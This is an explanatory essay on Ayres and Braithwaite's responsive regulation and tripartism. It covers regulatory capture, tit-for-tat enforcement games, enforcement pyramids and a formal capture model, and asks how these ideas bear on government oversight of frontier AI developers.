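# Responsive regulation and tripartism: whether close relations between regulators and firms can aid the oversight of frontier AI

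## Why regulators' closeness to firms is disputed

Responsive regulation is a theory of how public authorities should enforce the law against businesses. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, set it out in an article, *Tripartism* (1991), and a book, *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They advise a regulator to cooperate with a firm at first, get tougher if the firm cheats, and return to cooperation once it reforms. They recognized that this approach carries a risk, because officials who work closely with an industry may come to serve its interests. As a safeguard, they proposed tripartism, which makes an outside group a third party to the dealings between regulator and firm.

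### What regulators do and what they need from firms

A regulator is a public body that oversees how firms do things such as mine coal, sell medicines or run nursing homes. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Colin Scott describes the core of this work as making rules and overseeing compliance with them at arm's length. Depending on its legal powers, a regulator may also grant licences, inspect premises, impose fines and prosecute. Compliance means doing what the rules require, but a firm can follow the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. Ayres and Braithwaite say regulators should get tough with firms that use loopholes this way.

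A firm knows much of what its regulator needs to know before the regulator does. An inspector may visit a mine a few times a year, while its managers are there every day. Medicines agencies judge a new drug largely on trials that the manufacturer has run or paid for. An agency may have the legal power to demand documents, but its officials have to know which ones to ask for, and a firm that expects a prosecution has good reason to hand over as little as it can. A firm that trusts its regulator may report a fault early and explain how to fix it cheaply. Getting this information is a large part of the case for close relations, but relying on the firm for it is also part of the case against them, because whoever supplies the facts can bias the conclusions.

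In practice, regulators have mostly chosen persuasion. According to Scott, Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied ninety-six Australian agencies in the 1980s and found that they relied largely on education and advice and kept formal sanctions for the worst or most persistent offenders. When Ayres and Braithwaite wrote, most regulators favoured persuasion and most scholars of regulation favoured deterrence. Many of the scholars took the regulators' gentleness as a sign that industry had won them over, while the regulators tended to think the scholars had no idea how to get results.

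### The idea of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees at the public's expense. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, compares it to a war in which the firms defeat the agency and make it their vassal. He excludes cases where the legislature meant to favour the industry from the start. Other writers use the term more loosely, which accounts for some of the disagreement about how common capture is.

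Concern about regulatory capture predates the term. William Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, points out that earlier American reformers knew private interests could corrupt public institutions. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railroads. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railroads as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, including Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, who caution that it records one interested lawyer's prediction and is not direct evidence of what the commission later did.

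In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein theorised that regulatory commissions pass through gestation, a vigorous youth, a maturity in which they lose their energy, and an old age of decline. On the usual reading, a reform movement wins the creation of an agency and then loses interest, which leaves the industry as the only group still paying attention. Barry Weingast (1978) objected that Bernstein never specified the mechanism that turns an agency towards the industry, and that some agencies recover. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, took up antitrust and consumer protection again after years of sheltering small businesses from competition.

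Some six years after the book, Bernstein himself observed in *The Regulatory Process* that the claim of capture had gained credence partly through repetition and that scholars had rarely published in-depth studies of it. He also noticed that regulators and firms can see things alike without capture. No firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so in safety regulation the two sides may agree about much of what the public needs.

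The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, made the more radical claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". On this view the agency need not decline, because it served the industry all along. Industries want to use the state's power to coerce people, and may seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought cash was usually a worse choice than a barrier, because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share of the money. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938. Industries can get such favours because a firm with millions at stake will pay for lobbying and campaign contributions, while a voter who stands to lose a few dollars has little reason even to find out about them.

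Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis required. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where railroads carried freight over long distances and trucks threatened them least. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation. Long rail hauls may simply be more common in sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a regulator concerned only with the public would also have allowed them.

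Sam Peltzman, another economist, put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976 and softened it. Peltzman's regulator wants political support from consumers as well as from the industry, so it seldom gives the industry everything. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas. Carrigan and Coglianese note that this is hard to reconcile with the stronger version of the theory, in which industries acquire regulation to keep rivals out. Peltzman has since offered a less absolute reading of Stigler, according to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), on the blog Conversable Economist. He still holds that even rules that improve health or safety can favour big firms, because small ones struggle to bear the cost.

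Carpenter and Moss want a much higher standard of proof for capture. Anyone who alleges it should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to cause a good part of it. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. By their standard, a friendly relationship between an inspector and a manager, or an official's move to a job in the industry, is grounds for suspicion but not proof of capture.

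### The usual precautions

Governments take precautions against close relations between regulators and firms without waiting for proof of harm, and Ayres and Braithwaite list three standard ones. An agency can rotate its staff, so that inspectors do not deal with a firm long enough to form a friendship or a corrupt bargain. Legislators can narrow officials' discretion to decide how a rule applies in a particular case, which leaves officials fewer favours to grant. Or one agency can oversee several industries, so that it does not depend on any one of them. Scott adds the appointment of outsiders with no history in the industry.

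Each of these precautions has a drawback. Inspectors who move on take their knowledge of the plant with them. Officials with little discretion have to follow the rules even when everyone involved can see a cheaper way to cut pollution. Ayres and Braithwaite used game theory to argue that the precautions also do more serious harm, because they remove the conditions under which a regulator and a firm can learn to cooperate at all.

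### Cooperation as a repeated game

Suppose that a firm and a regulator deal with each other only once. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the regulator can be flexible or go straight to punishment. The firm does better by evading in either case, because it can take advantage of a flexible regulator and a punitive one would not reward good faith with leniency. The regulator also has reason to punish whatever the firm does, since strictness gets more out of a willing firm and limits the damage from an unwilling one. This is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, in which the firm evades, the regulator punishes, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

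A firm that expects to meet the same regulator next year has something to lose by cheating now. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied which strategies do well in repeated games, partly by running computer tournaments between them. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, often did best. John Scholz applied tit-for-tat to regulation in 1984. Its advantages, according to Ayres and Braithwaite, are that it is never the first to stop cooperating, that a persistent cheat can exploit it only once, and that a firm that reforms regains cooperation almost at once. It is also simple enough for the other side to recognise.

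Cooperation can arise only if the regulator and the firm both think another round is likely and care about what happens in it. Even then it is not guaranteed, because repeated games usually have many stable outcomes, some of them much worse for both sides. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that the players will settle on the best one.

Tit-for-tat depends on regulators and firms dealing with each other repeatedly, but repeated contact can also lead to capture. In Grabosky and Braithwaite's Australian study, agencies were more likely to take a cooperative line when they oversaw few companies, when those companies belonged to a single industry, when the same inspectors kept dealing with the same firms, and when many of the inspectors had come from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that these findings fit both the tit-for-tat and capture theories, and they think that both processes are real.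 Repeated contact lets people build trust, but it also lets them sound out whether the other side would take a bribe and keep quiet about it. Ayres and Braithwaite remark that this is why people looking for police corruption look at vice squads, who see the same offenders again and again, before they look at detectives who deal with burglars.

By the same reasoning, the precautions also make cooperation harder. Rotating inspectors or spreading an agency's staff across every industry makes it unlikely that a firm will deal with the same inspector again. Narrow discretion leaves a regulator with little to offer a firm in return for good behaviour.

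### Where the theory came from and what it claims

Braithwaite had reached tit-for-tat differently, through fieldwork. He published studies of drug companies in 1984 and coal mines in 1985, and he and several colleagues were still working on a study of nursing homes when the book came out. For this research he interviewed executives and watched inspectors and managers deal with each other. It led him to doubt that money alone explained what firms did. In places where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, he saw nursing homes agree to expensive changes because the law required them or because the inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit. He also often heard managers talk about responsibility without acting on it. Regulators therefore needed an approach that suited both kinds of manager, and in *To Punish or Persuade* (1985) he had already argued for trying persuasion first and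 punishing those who abused it. Ayres supplied the formal game theory when the two began working together, and by Braithwaite's account the name "responsive regulation" dates only from then.

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote Responsive Regulation at the end of a decade of argument over deregulation, a debate they aimed to transcend. They thought it was wrong to call the 1980s an era of deregulation. Under President Reagan, federal enforcement of the Clean Water Act had dropped by 1982 to 27 percent of its 1977 peak, but two years later it was 30 percent above the 1977 level. The federal workplace safety agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Reagan's first term and fifty-seven in his second. Ayres and Braithwaite considered such swings about the worst compromise available, and they hoped the left and the right could at least agree on a steadier method.

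Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator should not rely consistently on either punishment or persuasion. Firms that care only about money will take advantage of a regulator who always persuades. Constant punishment uses up money and time in court, and it alienates managers who would have complied anyway. "To reject punitive regulation is naive," they write, and they want regulators to hold a range of sanctions, the enforcement pyramid, up to the loss of a firm's licence. They do not recommend closeness for its own sake, and cooperation lasts only as long as the firm keeps its side of the bargain. Braithwaite has since warned, more bluntly than most critics, that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party is involved. Ayres and Braithwaite called their case for tripartism purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds.

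### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are few, and the officials who oversee them deal with the same companies repeatedly. Governments need the developers' cooperation to examine a model before its release, or to learn how it was trained and what went wrong in internal tests. People with the skills to judge such things are scarce, and many of them work or have worked for the developers. These conditions closely match those listed in the Australian study, so both the benefits of cooperation and the risk of capture are likely to be large. Rapid technical change makes the problem worse. Ayres and Braithwaite held that regulators must rely on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and Bernstein had warned that where technology is new and unsettled, the line between regulating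 an industry and promoting it may disappear. Much of the evidence also stays confidential for commercial or security reasons, so when a regulator treats a developer leniently, the public often cannot tell whether the developer earned it.

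## The case for cooperation backed by escalating sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite advise regulators to cooperate first because people in business have mixed motives, and a regulator usually cannot tell in advance which motive will guide a firm's conduct. Much of their evidence comes from nursing homes. Some managers cared about residents only so far as good care brought in money. More often, managers set a minimum standard of care, met it for every resident, and then pursued profit. The minimum could be dismal, little more than food, basic medical attention and cleanliness. Yet the owners of two homes with standards this low kept looking after residents who had run out of money, at a substantial loss, because they would not put them out on the street. Many church and charity homes put care first and gave the best they could until the money ran out.

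The same person could also behave quite differently from one hour to the next. Braithwaite spent three days watching an administrator who cared deeply about her residents and also enjoyed having power over them. Inspectors tried to get her to make changes by appealing to her concern for the residents, while being careful not to provoke her domineering side.

A regulator who punishes first does the most damage with managers who see their work as a calling. One administrator complained that nurses from another agency always assumed the worst. Ayres and Braithwaite expect managers treated this way to defend themselves instead of policing their own conduct. Companies share legal tactics and look for loopholes. Officials respond with more detailed rules, and inspectors end up checking small, visible violations instead of larger hazards.

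Trust can also leave regulators open to deception. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, reports that many inspectors from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, could recall being duped by a firm whose earlier good behaviour had made their visits casual. Scholz, like Ayres and Braithwaite, cites an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked on American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5 percent.

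That is one official's impression, and the nursing-home interviews cannot establish how common each kind of firm is either. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator does not need to know this, because tit-for-tat suits every kind of firm and the regulator can respond to what each one does. Tit-for-tat only works if the regulator notices when a firm cheats.

Friendly inspectors can get employees to tell them about violations. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head of nursing take the inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it. On nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia, the team nearly always got a useful tip from somebody on the staff. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, inspectors who behave like police hear little, while friendly ones can learn enough to support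 a prosecution. The regulator must still punish some people, because employees talk partly to protect themselves and would have nothing to fear from an agency that never punished anyone.

### Scholz's pollution example

Scholz worked out when cooperation would last between a firm that cares only about its costs and a regulator that cares only about results. He started from two air-pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gases) would have, and cost less. In another, the two sides fought for years over a similar rule, and the firm finally installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as poorly as it could. Scholz put rough figures on these outcomes and made up two more for situations where only one side cooperates.

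| Firm | Regulator | Pollution removed per year | Firm's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Flexible | 100 tons | $2 million |
| Complies | Strict | 125 tons | $4 million |
| Evades | Flexible | 50 tons | $1 million |
| Evades | Strict | 75 tons | $3 million |

The firm pays $4 million if it redesigns its production in good faith and the regulator then insists on the scubber as well. It pays only $1 million if it exaggerates its results and a trusting regulator believes it. Evading saves the firm $1 million that year whether the regulator is strict or trusting, and being strict gains the regulator 25 tons whether or not the firm evades. So in a single encounter the firm evades and the regulator is strict, which yields 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. They could have had 100 tons for $2 million if both had cooperated.

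If a regulator and a firm meet every year, each must weigh this year's gain against later losses. Let *w* be the value today of a dollar, or a ton, that arrives in the next round. Scholz calculates this discount factor by multiplying the usual discount for waiting by the chance that there will be another round, so *w* is zero for a firm that is sure this round is the last.

If the regulator plays tit-for-tat, a firm that cheats for one year and then complies again saves $1 million now. The next year it pays $4 million instead of $2 million, because the regulator is strict while the firm complies. That extra $2 million is worth 2*w* million dollars now, so the firm loses overall if *w* is above 1/2. Cheating every other year repeats the same gain and loss. A firm that cheats for good saves $1 million once and pays an extra $1 million in every later year. Those extra payments are worth *w*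 + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*) million dollars, which is also more than the firm saved when *w* is above 1/2.

The regulator faces the same threshold when the firm plays tit-for-tat. If the regulator is strict with a compliant firm for one year, it gains 25 tons, but the firm retaliates the next year and the regulator gets 50 tons instead of 100, a loss of 50*w*. Permanent strictness gains 25 tons once and loses 25 tons every year after. Cooperation is therefore stable if *w* is at least 1/2 for both sides, though at exactly 1/2 both do equally well by cooperating or cheating. Scholz relies on a proof by Axelrod that if neither constant cheating nor cheating every other round does better than cooperating against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. The two thresholds match only because of the payoffs Scholz chose, and could differ with others.

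A regulator that is slow to detect evasion can lose a firm's cooperation even if the two expect to deal with each other for decades. Scholz took the cost of capital for an average industrial company to be about 20 percent a year, which he translated into a *w* of 0.8 for a firm that is almost certain to meet the regulator again. That is well above the threshold of one half, and on that figure the firm would do better to cheat only if the chance of another round fell below about 63 percent. But a round lasts until the regulator finds out what the firm has done. If that takes two years, Scholz calculated, *w* falls to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, four years would bring it down to 0.41, and the firm would do better to cheat.

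Scholz thought this helped explain why newer American agencies with very wide responsibilities relied more on strict enforcement. OSHA had about 1,515 workplaces for each inspector, while California's milk and dairy inspectors had 63 each. Firms close to bankruptcy are also poor candidates for cooperation, since they care little about the future.

The regulator can make cooperation more attractive. In another of Scholz's examples, letting cooperative firms use methods that are 10 percent cheaper lowers the *w* the firm needs from 0.67 to 0.23. But the regulator may also be tempted to ask for too much, using the inspection hours it has saved on cooperative firms to inspect those same firms more closely. The firms would then be doing more than the regulator could have forced them to do, while still facing the strict enforcement they had cooperated to avoid, and would have good reason to resist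 together.

### The two pyramids

Simple tit-for-tat offers the regulator only cooperation or punishment, whereas the enforcement pyramid has several steps. In Ayres and Braithwaite's main example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. If the firm still holds out, the regulator shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes the licence. The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. Ayres and Braithwaite thought this series might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, and that other fields, such as banking, would need different measures.

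Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator is weak if its only power is to close a business. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that no government would allow it for an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. They compare it to making rape punishable by death, which leads juries to acquit when they find the penalty excessive. They also imagine five offences of increasing seriousness and a law with just two penalties, which fit the third and fourth. The two lesser offences go unpunished because both penalties would be too harsh. The penalty for the worst offence is too light, so a bold enough firm may find it profitable to commit.

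Intermediate sanctions also deal with a weakness in tit-for-tat that the political scientists Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin had pointed out. Regulators usually negotiate over compliance, so a rational firm may hold out even when complying would be cheap. Delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. Holding out stops being worthwhile if penalties and the frequency of inspections keep rising until the firm complies.

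Even near the top of the scale of sanctions, the regulator can reward cooperation. A firm that helps carry out its own punishment can get through it sooner, and the regulator spends less on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded Gulf Oil and the stockbroker E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers to report publicly on misconduct in their companies.

The other pyramid applies to an entire industry, and its levels are ways of regulating. At the bottom, the government negotiates a goal and lets the industry regulate itself. If firms abuse this, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. The next level is command regulation, in which the government writes detailed rules and its officials decide when to punish violations. At the top, officials must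 punish every violation. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to an army that shows the enemy it cannot retreat by burning the bridges behind it. Each higher level gives the state more power to enforce and makes regulation more rigid and hostile.

The whole industry suffers if the government moves up a level, so the industry's trade association has a reason to discipline members that cheat. Ayres and Braithwaite predict that most regulation will stay near the bottom of both pyramids if everyone knows the government can use the upper levels. They think a government that rules out harsh measures from the start will get less voluntary compliance.

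### The benign big gun

A benign big gun is a regulator that has very severe powers but rarely uses them, and usually cooperates with the firms it oversees. The idea is based on a group of agencies in the Australian study of ninety-six regulators. The Reserve Bank could take over a bank, the Broadcasting Tribunal could close a station by revoking its licence, and drug regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent heavily on developing it. These agencies rarely used such powers or prosecuted anyone, and commentators called the Tribunal's approach "regulation by raised eyebrows".

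Ayres and Braithwaite inferred that cooperation would be most successful where a regulator plays tit-for-tat, has a full range of sanctions, and can ultimately impose a very severe one. The Australian data could not test this because they did not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* describes the idea as tentative and calls for fieldwork. An agency that never uses its powers may have no need to, but it may also be too timid or too close to the industry to try. The Tribunal is an awkward example for another reason, which is that Ayres and Braithwaite also use taking a television station off the air as an example of a threat too drastic to be credible. In Scholz's model, a heavier penalty encourages cooperation only if it widens the gap between what cooperative firms and cheats can expect, so adding the same amount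 to everyone's penalty makes no difference.

Ayres and Braithwaite also explain why regulators should keep the threat of severe sanctions in the background. They imagine a taxpayer called Smith who thinks of a way to cheat on his return. He briefly thinks of trouble with the tax office, then goes back to seeing himself as an honest man without working out the odds. A month later an auditor finds a mistake in the return and accuses him of cheating. Smith now wants to beat the tax office. If the auditor had treated the mistake as a misunderstanding, Smith would probably have apologised and paid. In psychological experiments, many of them with children and students, people were less likely to adopt a value as their own when they attributed their good behaviour to a reward or a threat. Those experiments are weak evidence about company boards, though Braithwaite's interviews with executives suggest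 the same.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought OSHA did the opposite of what it should. Its inspectors constantly imposed small fines, which annoyed firms, but they had no serious threat to fall back on.

Firms' beliefs about a regulator's powers may matter more than the powers themselves. Keith Hawkins, who studied British water-pollution inspectors, found that they relied heavily on bluff. Courts imposed tiny fines, so the inspectors talked about the humiliation of a court appearance and gave the impression that one step would lead inevitably to the next. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this could last in a country as litigious as the United States, where a determined firm could expose the bluff. A regulator with real power runs a similar risk, because other firms will notice if it loses in court or backs down under political pressure the first time it uses that power. Ayres and Braithwaite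 suggested that one famous victory over a powerful company might instead strengthen a regulator's credibility for years.

### How enforced self-regulation would work

Ayres and Braithwaite devote a chapter to enforced self-regulation, which would let the state use a firm's knowledge of its own hazards without simply trusting the firm. The government would require the firm to write rules for its particular risks. After hearing from public-interest groups, officials would approve the rules or send them back for revision, and would reject any that fell below minimum standards set by the legislature. The firm would pay for an internal compliance group to inspect its operations. If management overruled the group, the group's director would have to tell the regulator, and failing to do so would be a crime. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence. Government inspectors would mainly check that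 the compliance group was independent and competent, but would also do some spot checks themselves.

The main attraction is that insiders can find things that outsiders cannot. An American drug-company executive said that staff were told to volunteer nothing to government inspectors beyond answers to their questions, while the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. A quality manager at another firm suspected that laboratory staff were ignoring test results that showed a drug was too weak, so he slipped weak samples into their work to see if they would report them. A government inspector had no legal authority to do this. Rules tailored to each firm would also be quicker to change. When researchers discovered a new hazard, every firm could start revising its rules at once, without waiting for the whole industry to agree on a common standard.

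Parts of this already existed. Airlines proposed the operating procedures for a new route, and the aviation authority approved them and punished departures from them. American coal mine operators wrote their own plans for supporting the roof. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. Ayres and Braithwaite knew of no other case in which an executive had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules.

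In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring laboratories that tested drugs to have internal quality units. The companies objected that the units would stop writing frankly if officials could read their findings. The agency agreed not to ask for those findings in routine inspections, although a court could still order their disclosure. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a different compromise, in which the reports stay secret as long as management follows the unit's advice. If management refuses to correct a violation, the regulator and public-interest groups hear about it. This protects frank reporting, but outsiders learn nothing when the unit and management make the same mistake.

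Readers of Ayres and Braithwaite's early drafts worried most about whether a compliance group could ever be independent. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that managers can always find ways to make life miserable for its members, such as cutting their travel or moving their offices. They suggest having the group report directly to the chief executive. In some drug companies, only the chief executive could overrule the quality director's decision on a batch, and had to do so in writing, which few would want to do for the sake of one batch. Braithwaite had also seen compliance staff win many arguments with executives who wanted to put profit first, which shows that the arrangement can work but doesn't establish how often it does.

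They admit there is no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies would write their rules to suit themselves, and add only that firms find loopholes in government rules as well. Where the danger of a cosy local deal is too great, as with the amount of dust allowed in a coal mine, they want a single, non-negotiable national limit. Small firms could not support a compliance group and would still need government inspectors.

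The scheme also requires officials who can judge what a firm proposes. Mine regulators told Braithwaite that this was mostly routine. About 90 percent of dust-control plans were agency questionnaires that the company had filled in. But an innovative plan could take up to thirty days of an official's time, so approval would be slowest and hardest in industries where firms are always trying something new.

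### Limits of the approach

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a purely profit-minded firm that meets the regulator only once, as happens in many kinds of fraud. Even then, the state should not try to prosecute every offender, because it could afford to prosecute only the most serious offences. Incentives also fail with some owners. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing-home proprietors who so resented government orders that they let officials close their homes rather than obey. Fines are useless against such people, so the regulator needs powers that physically stop the harm, such as revoking a licence or moving the residents out.

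Unequal power is harder to deal with. Braithwaite noticed that Scholz's game treats the regulator and the firm as equals, and admitted that his own work did not explain how regulators choose their strategies. A rich company can outspend an agency in court or get politicians to restrain it. The book's suggestions about appearing invincible may help a regulator that is prepared to fight, but they do not explain why a weak regulator would be prepared to.

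The powers at the top of the pyramid are also dangerous, since officials could spare their friends or persecute the innocent. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted firms to have the right to appeal to independent courts, and the law to set the maximum penalty and the offences that can carry it. But every appeal gives the firm more time, and each defeat in court makes the regulator's next threat less believable. Ayres and Braithwaite thought courts would not be a sufficient check on their own, which is one reason they proposed tripartism.

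### Braithwaite's later revisions

Braithwaite has changed the theory considerably since 1992. He and his colleagues came to think regulators should build on firms' strengths as well as correct their failures, and they added a pyramid of supports alongside the pyramid of sanctions. According to Braithwaite, industry leaders can take self-regulation further than before and then bring laggards closer to their standards.

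Another change addresses states that cannot threaten a powerful company alone. Braithwaite noticed this problem in poor countries and, influenced by his colleague Peter Drahos, proposed a pyramid of networked escalation. A regulator whose own sanctions are too weak brings in more outside parties, such as campaign groups, other companies or foreign regulators, until their combined pressure is enough. This addresses unequal power more directly than bluffing does, but it depends on finding allies who know what the firm has done and have some leverage over it. Scott, who had criticised Braithwaite's theory for putting the state at its centre, has since substantially revised that criticism.

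Braithwaite now considers flexible listening more fundamental than the pyramid. *Street-Level Meta-Strategies* (Braithwaite 2021) describes responsive regulation as a way of moving among strategies rather than picking the best one. This flexibility makes the approach easier to adapt but harder to test, because almost any sequence of measures could count as responsive in hindsight.

Braithwaite has also limited the big-gun claim, which holds that a more fearsome last resort makes the gentler steps work better. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite 2014) considers pyramids with a violent measure at the top. It draws on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that it was less effective when a violent wing accompanied it. Braithwaite concluded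 that this refutes the benign big gun as a general theory of how people influence one another. The finding concerns rebellions, so it does not show that the threat of losing a licence fails to move a company. But it shows that a harsher last resort can make milder measures less effective, so a regulator cannot assume that adding a more severe penalty will help.

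## A formal model of harmful and beneficial capture

Cooperation and capture both grow out of regular dealings between a regulator and a small number of firms, and both make the regulator lenient. Ayres and Braithwaite extended Scholz's game to show how the two differ. They concluded that some capture is good for the public, a result they called surprising.

### The Australian agencies

The problem arose from a study of ninety-six Australian agencies. For *Of Manners Gentle*, Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986) interviewed senior officials, mostly during 1984, and counted the convictions each agency won over three years. Four conditions were associated with fewer convictions.

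| Condition | Median convictions with it | Median convictions without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency oversees fifty or fewer companies | 0 | 30.5 (over 1,000 companies) |
| The companies belong to one industry | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| The same inspectors regularly meet the same companies | 0.5 | 15 |
| Most inspectors come from the industry | 1.5 | 10 (under a quarter do) |

Cooperation and capture would both produce this pattern. Even the last condition fits both, because an inspector who used to work in mining still meets its managers through professional networks and may have friends among them. Conviction figures measure how lenient an agency is, not how well the firms it regulates behave, so they cannot show whether the pattern comes from cooperation or capture. Grabosky and Braithwaite declined to judge whether closeness was desirable.

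Two of the four links disappeared when Grabosky and Braithwaite controlled for size. Inspectors' background made no difference once they accounted for the size of the agency, and regular contact made no difference once they accounted for the size of the companies. The sixteen agencies that dealt mainly with unusually large companies won a median of 0.2 convictions per hundred staff, against 33 for the other agencies. Officials may spare big companies because they know them well or because they are afraid to take them on, but Grabosky and Braithwaite could not separate these explanations.

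Grabosky and Braithwaite identified the benign big guns from the same data, using a statistical method that groups agencies by their similarity on thirty-nine features. Seventeen agencies fell into this group, though some, such as the Patents Office, made little sense there. One of the features was whether an agency had enormous financial powers that it threatened to use but never did, so the researchers had partly built the group into their data. They found no group of agencies that combined encouragement of self-regulation with tough enforcement, a combination that is roughly what responsive regulation later called for.

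Officials also told Grabosky and Braithwaite, mostly off the record, about alleged corruption at nineteen agencies. Only twenty-three agencies could describe any precautions against it. In a further analysis, using data that Ayres and Braithwaite call highly speculative, corruption seemed more likely where an agency both cooperated closely with an industry and regularly punished it. This is plausible, because an official who never punishes anyone has no leniency to sell. One car dealer offered an investigator $1,000 to drop a case, and was fined $200. If the finding is right, it is awkward for responsive regulation, because a tit-for-tat regulator is supposed to both cooperate and punish.

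### How capture enters the game

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. An uncaptured regulator in their model cares only about the public's payoff, which leaves out the firm's profits. A captured regulator gives the firm's payoff a weight of α, the degree of capture, and the public's payoff the remaining weight:

regulator's payoff = α × (firm's payoff) + (1 − α) × (public's payoff)

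When α is 0 the regulator serves only the public, and when α is 1 it wants exactly what the firm wants.

Ayres and Braithwaite keep the algebra simple by measuring everything in money and giving both sides the same four possible payoffs. From best to worst, these are the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner (T), the reward for joint cooperation (R), the punishment when neither side cooperates (P), and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S). They assume that 2R is greater than T + S, so joint cooperation yields more in total than one side exploiting the other. The table adds two sets of made-up numbers, one in which conflict between the regulator and the firm is costly to both, and one in which conflict is mild because strict enforcement still works fairly well.

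| Firm | Regulator | Public's payoff, firm's payoff | Costly conflict | Mild conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | R, R | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Cooperates | Punishes | T, S | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Cheats | Cooperates | S, T | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Cheats | Punishes | P, P | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the firm cheats. If the regulator punishes it, the public and the firm both get P, so the regulator's payoff is P whatever α is. If the regulator lets the cheating go, its payoff is αT + (1 − α)S, or S + α(T − S). It therefore tolerates cheating once

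α > (P − S)/(T − S).

Now suppose the firm cooperates. A regulator who also cooperates gets R. One who takes advantage of the firm gets αS + (1 − α)T, or T − α(T − S), which shrinks as α rises because the regulator minds the harm to the firm more. It stops exploiting cooperative firms once

α > (T − R)/(T − S).

The first of these values can be called the tolerance threshold and the second the restraint threshold. Restraint alone does not make the firm cooperate, because if both sides choose at the same time, the firm does better by cheating whatever the regulator does. To address this, Ayres and Braithwaite suggest in a note to *Tripartism* that we think of the firm as lobbying and then choosing its conduct before the regulator responds. A firm that moves first can cooperate if it knows the regulator will not take advantage, and has a reason to do so if it knows the regulator would punish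 it for cheating.

### Two worked cases

When conflict is costly, no amount of capture makes the firm behave better. The tolerance threshold is (1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.2 and the restraint threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4, so as lobbying raises α, the regulator starts tolerating cheating before it stops exploiting cooperative firms. When α is 0.3, a firm gets 0 by cooperating and 5 by cheating. When α is 0.5, the regulator would treat a cooperative firm fairly, but the firm would get only 3 by cooperating and still gets 5 by cheating.

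When conflict is mild, the tolerance threshold is (3 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6 and the restraint threshold is (5 − 4)/(5 − 0) = 0.2. With α at 0.4, the regulator cooperates with a cooperative firm and punishes a cheating one. The firm gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by cheating, so it cooperates, and the public gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get from conflict. Once α passes 0.6, the regulator tolerates cheating in this case too, and the public gets nothing.

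The order of the thresholds depends partly on how much the public gains when the regulator punishes a firm that cheats. In the costly-conflict case, leaving the cheating unpunished lowers the public's payoff by only 1, so a slight bias towards the firm is enough to stop the regulator from punishing it. In the mild-conflict case, it lowers the public's payoff by 3.

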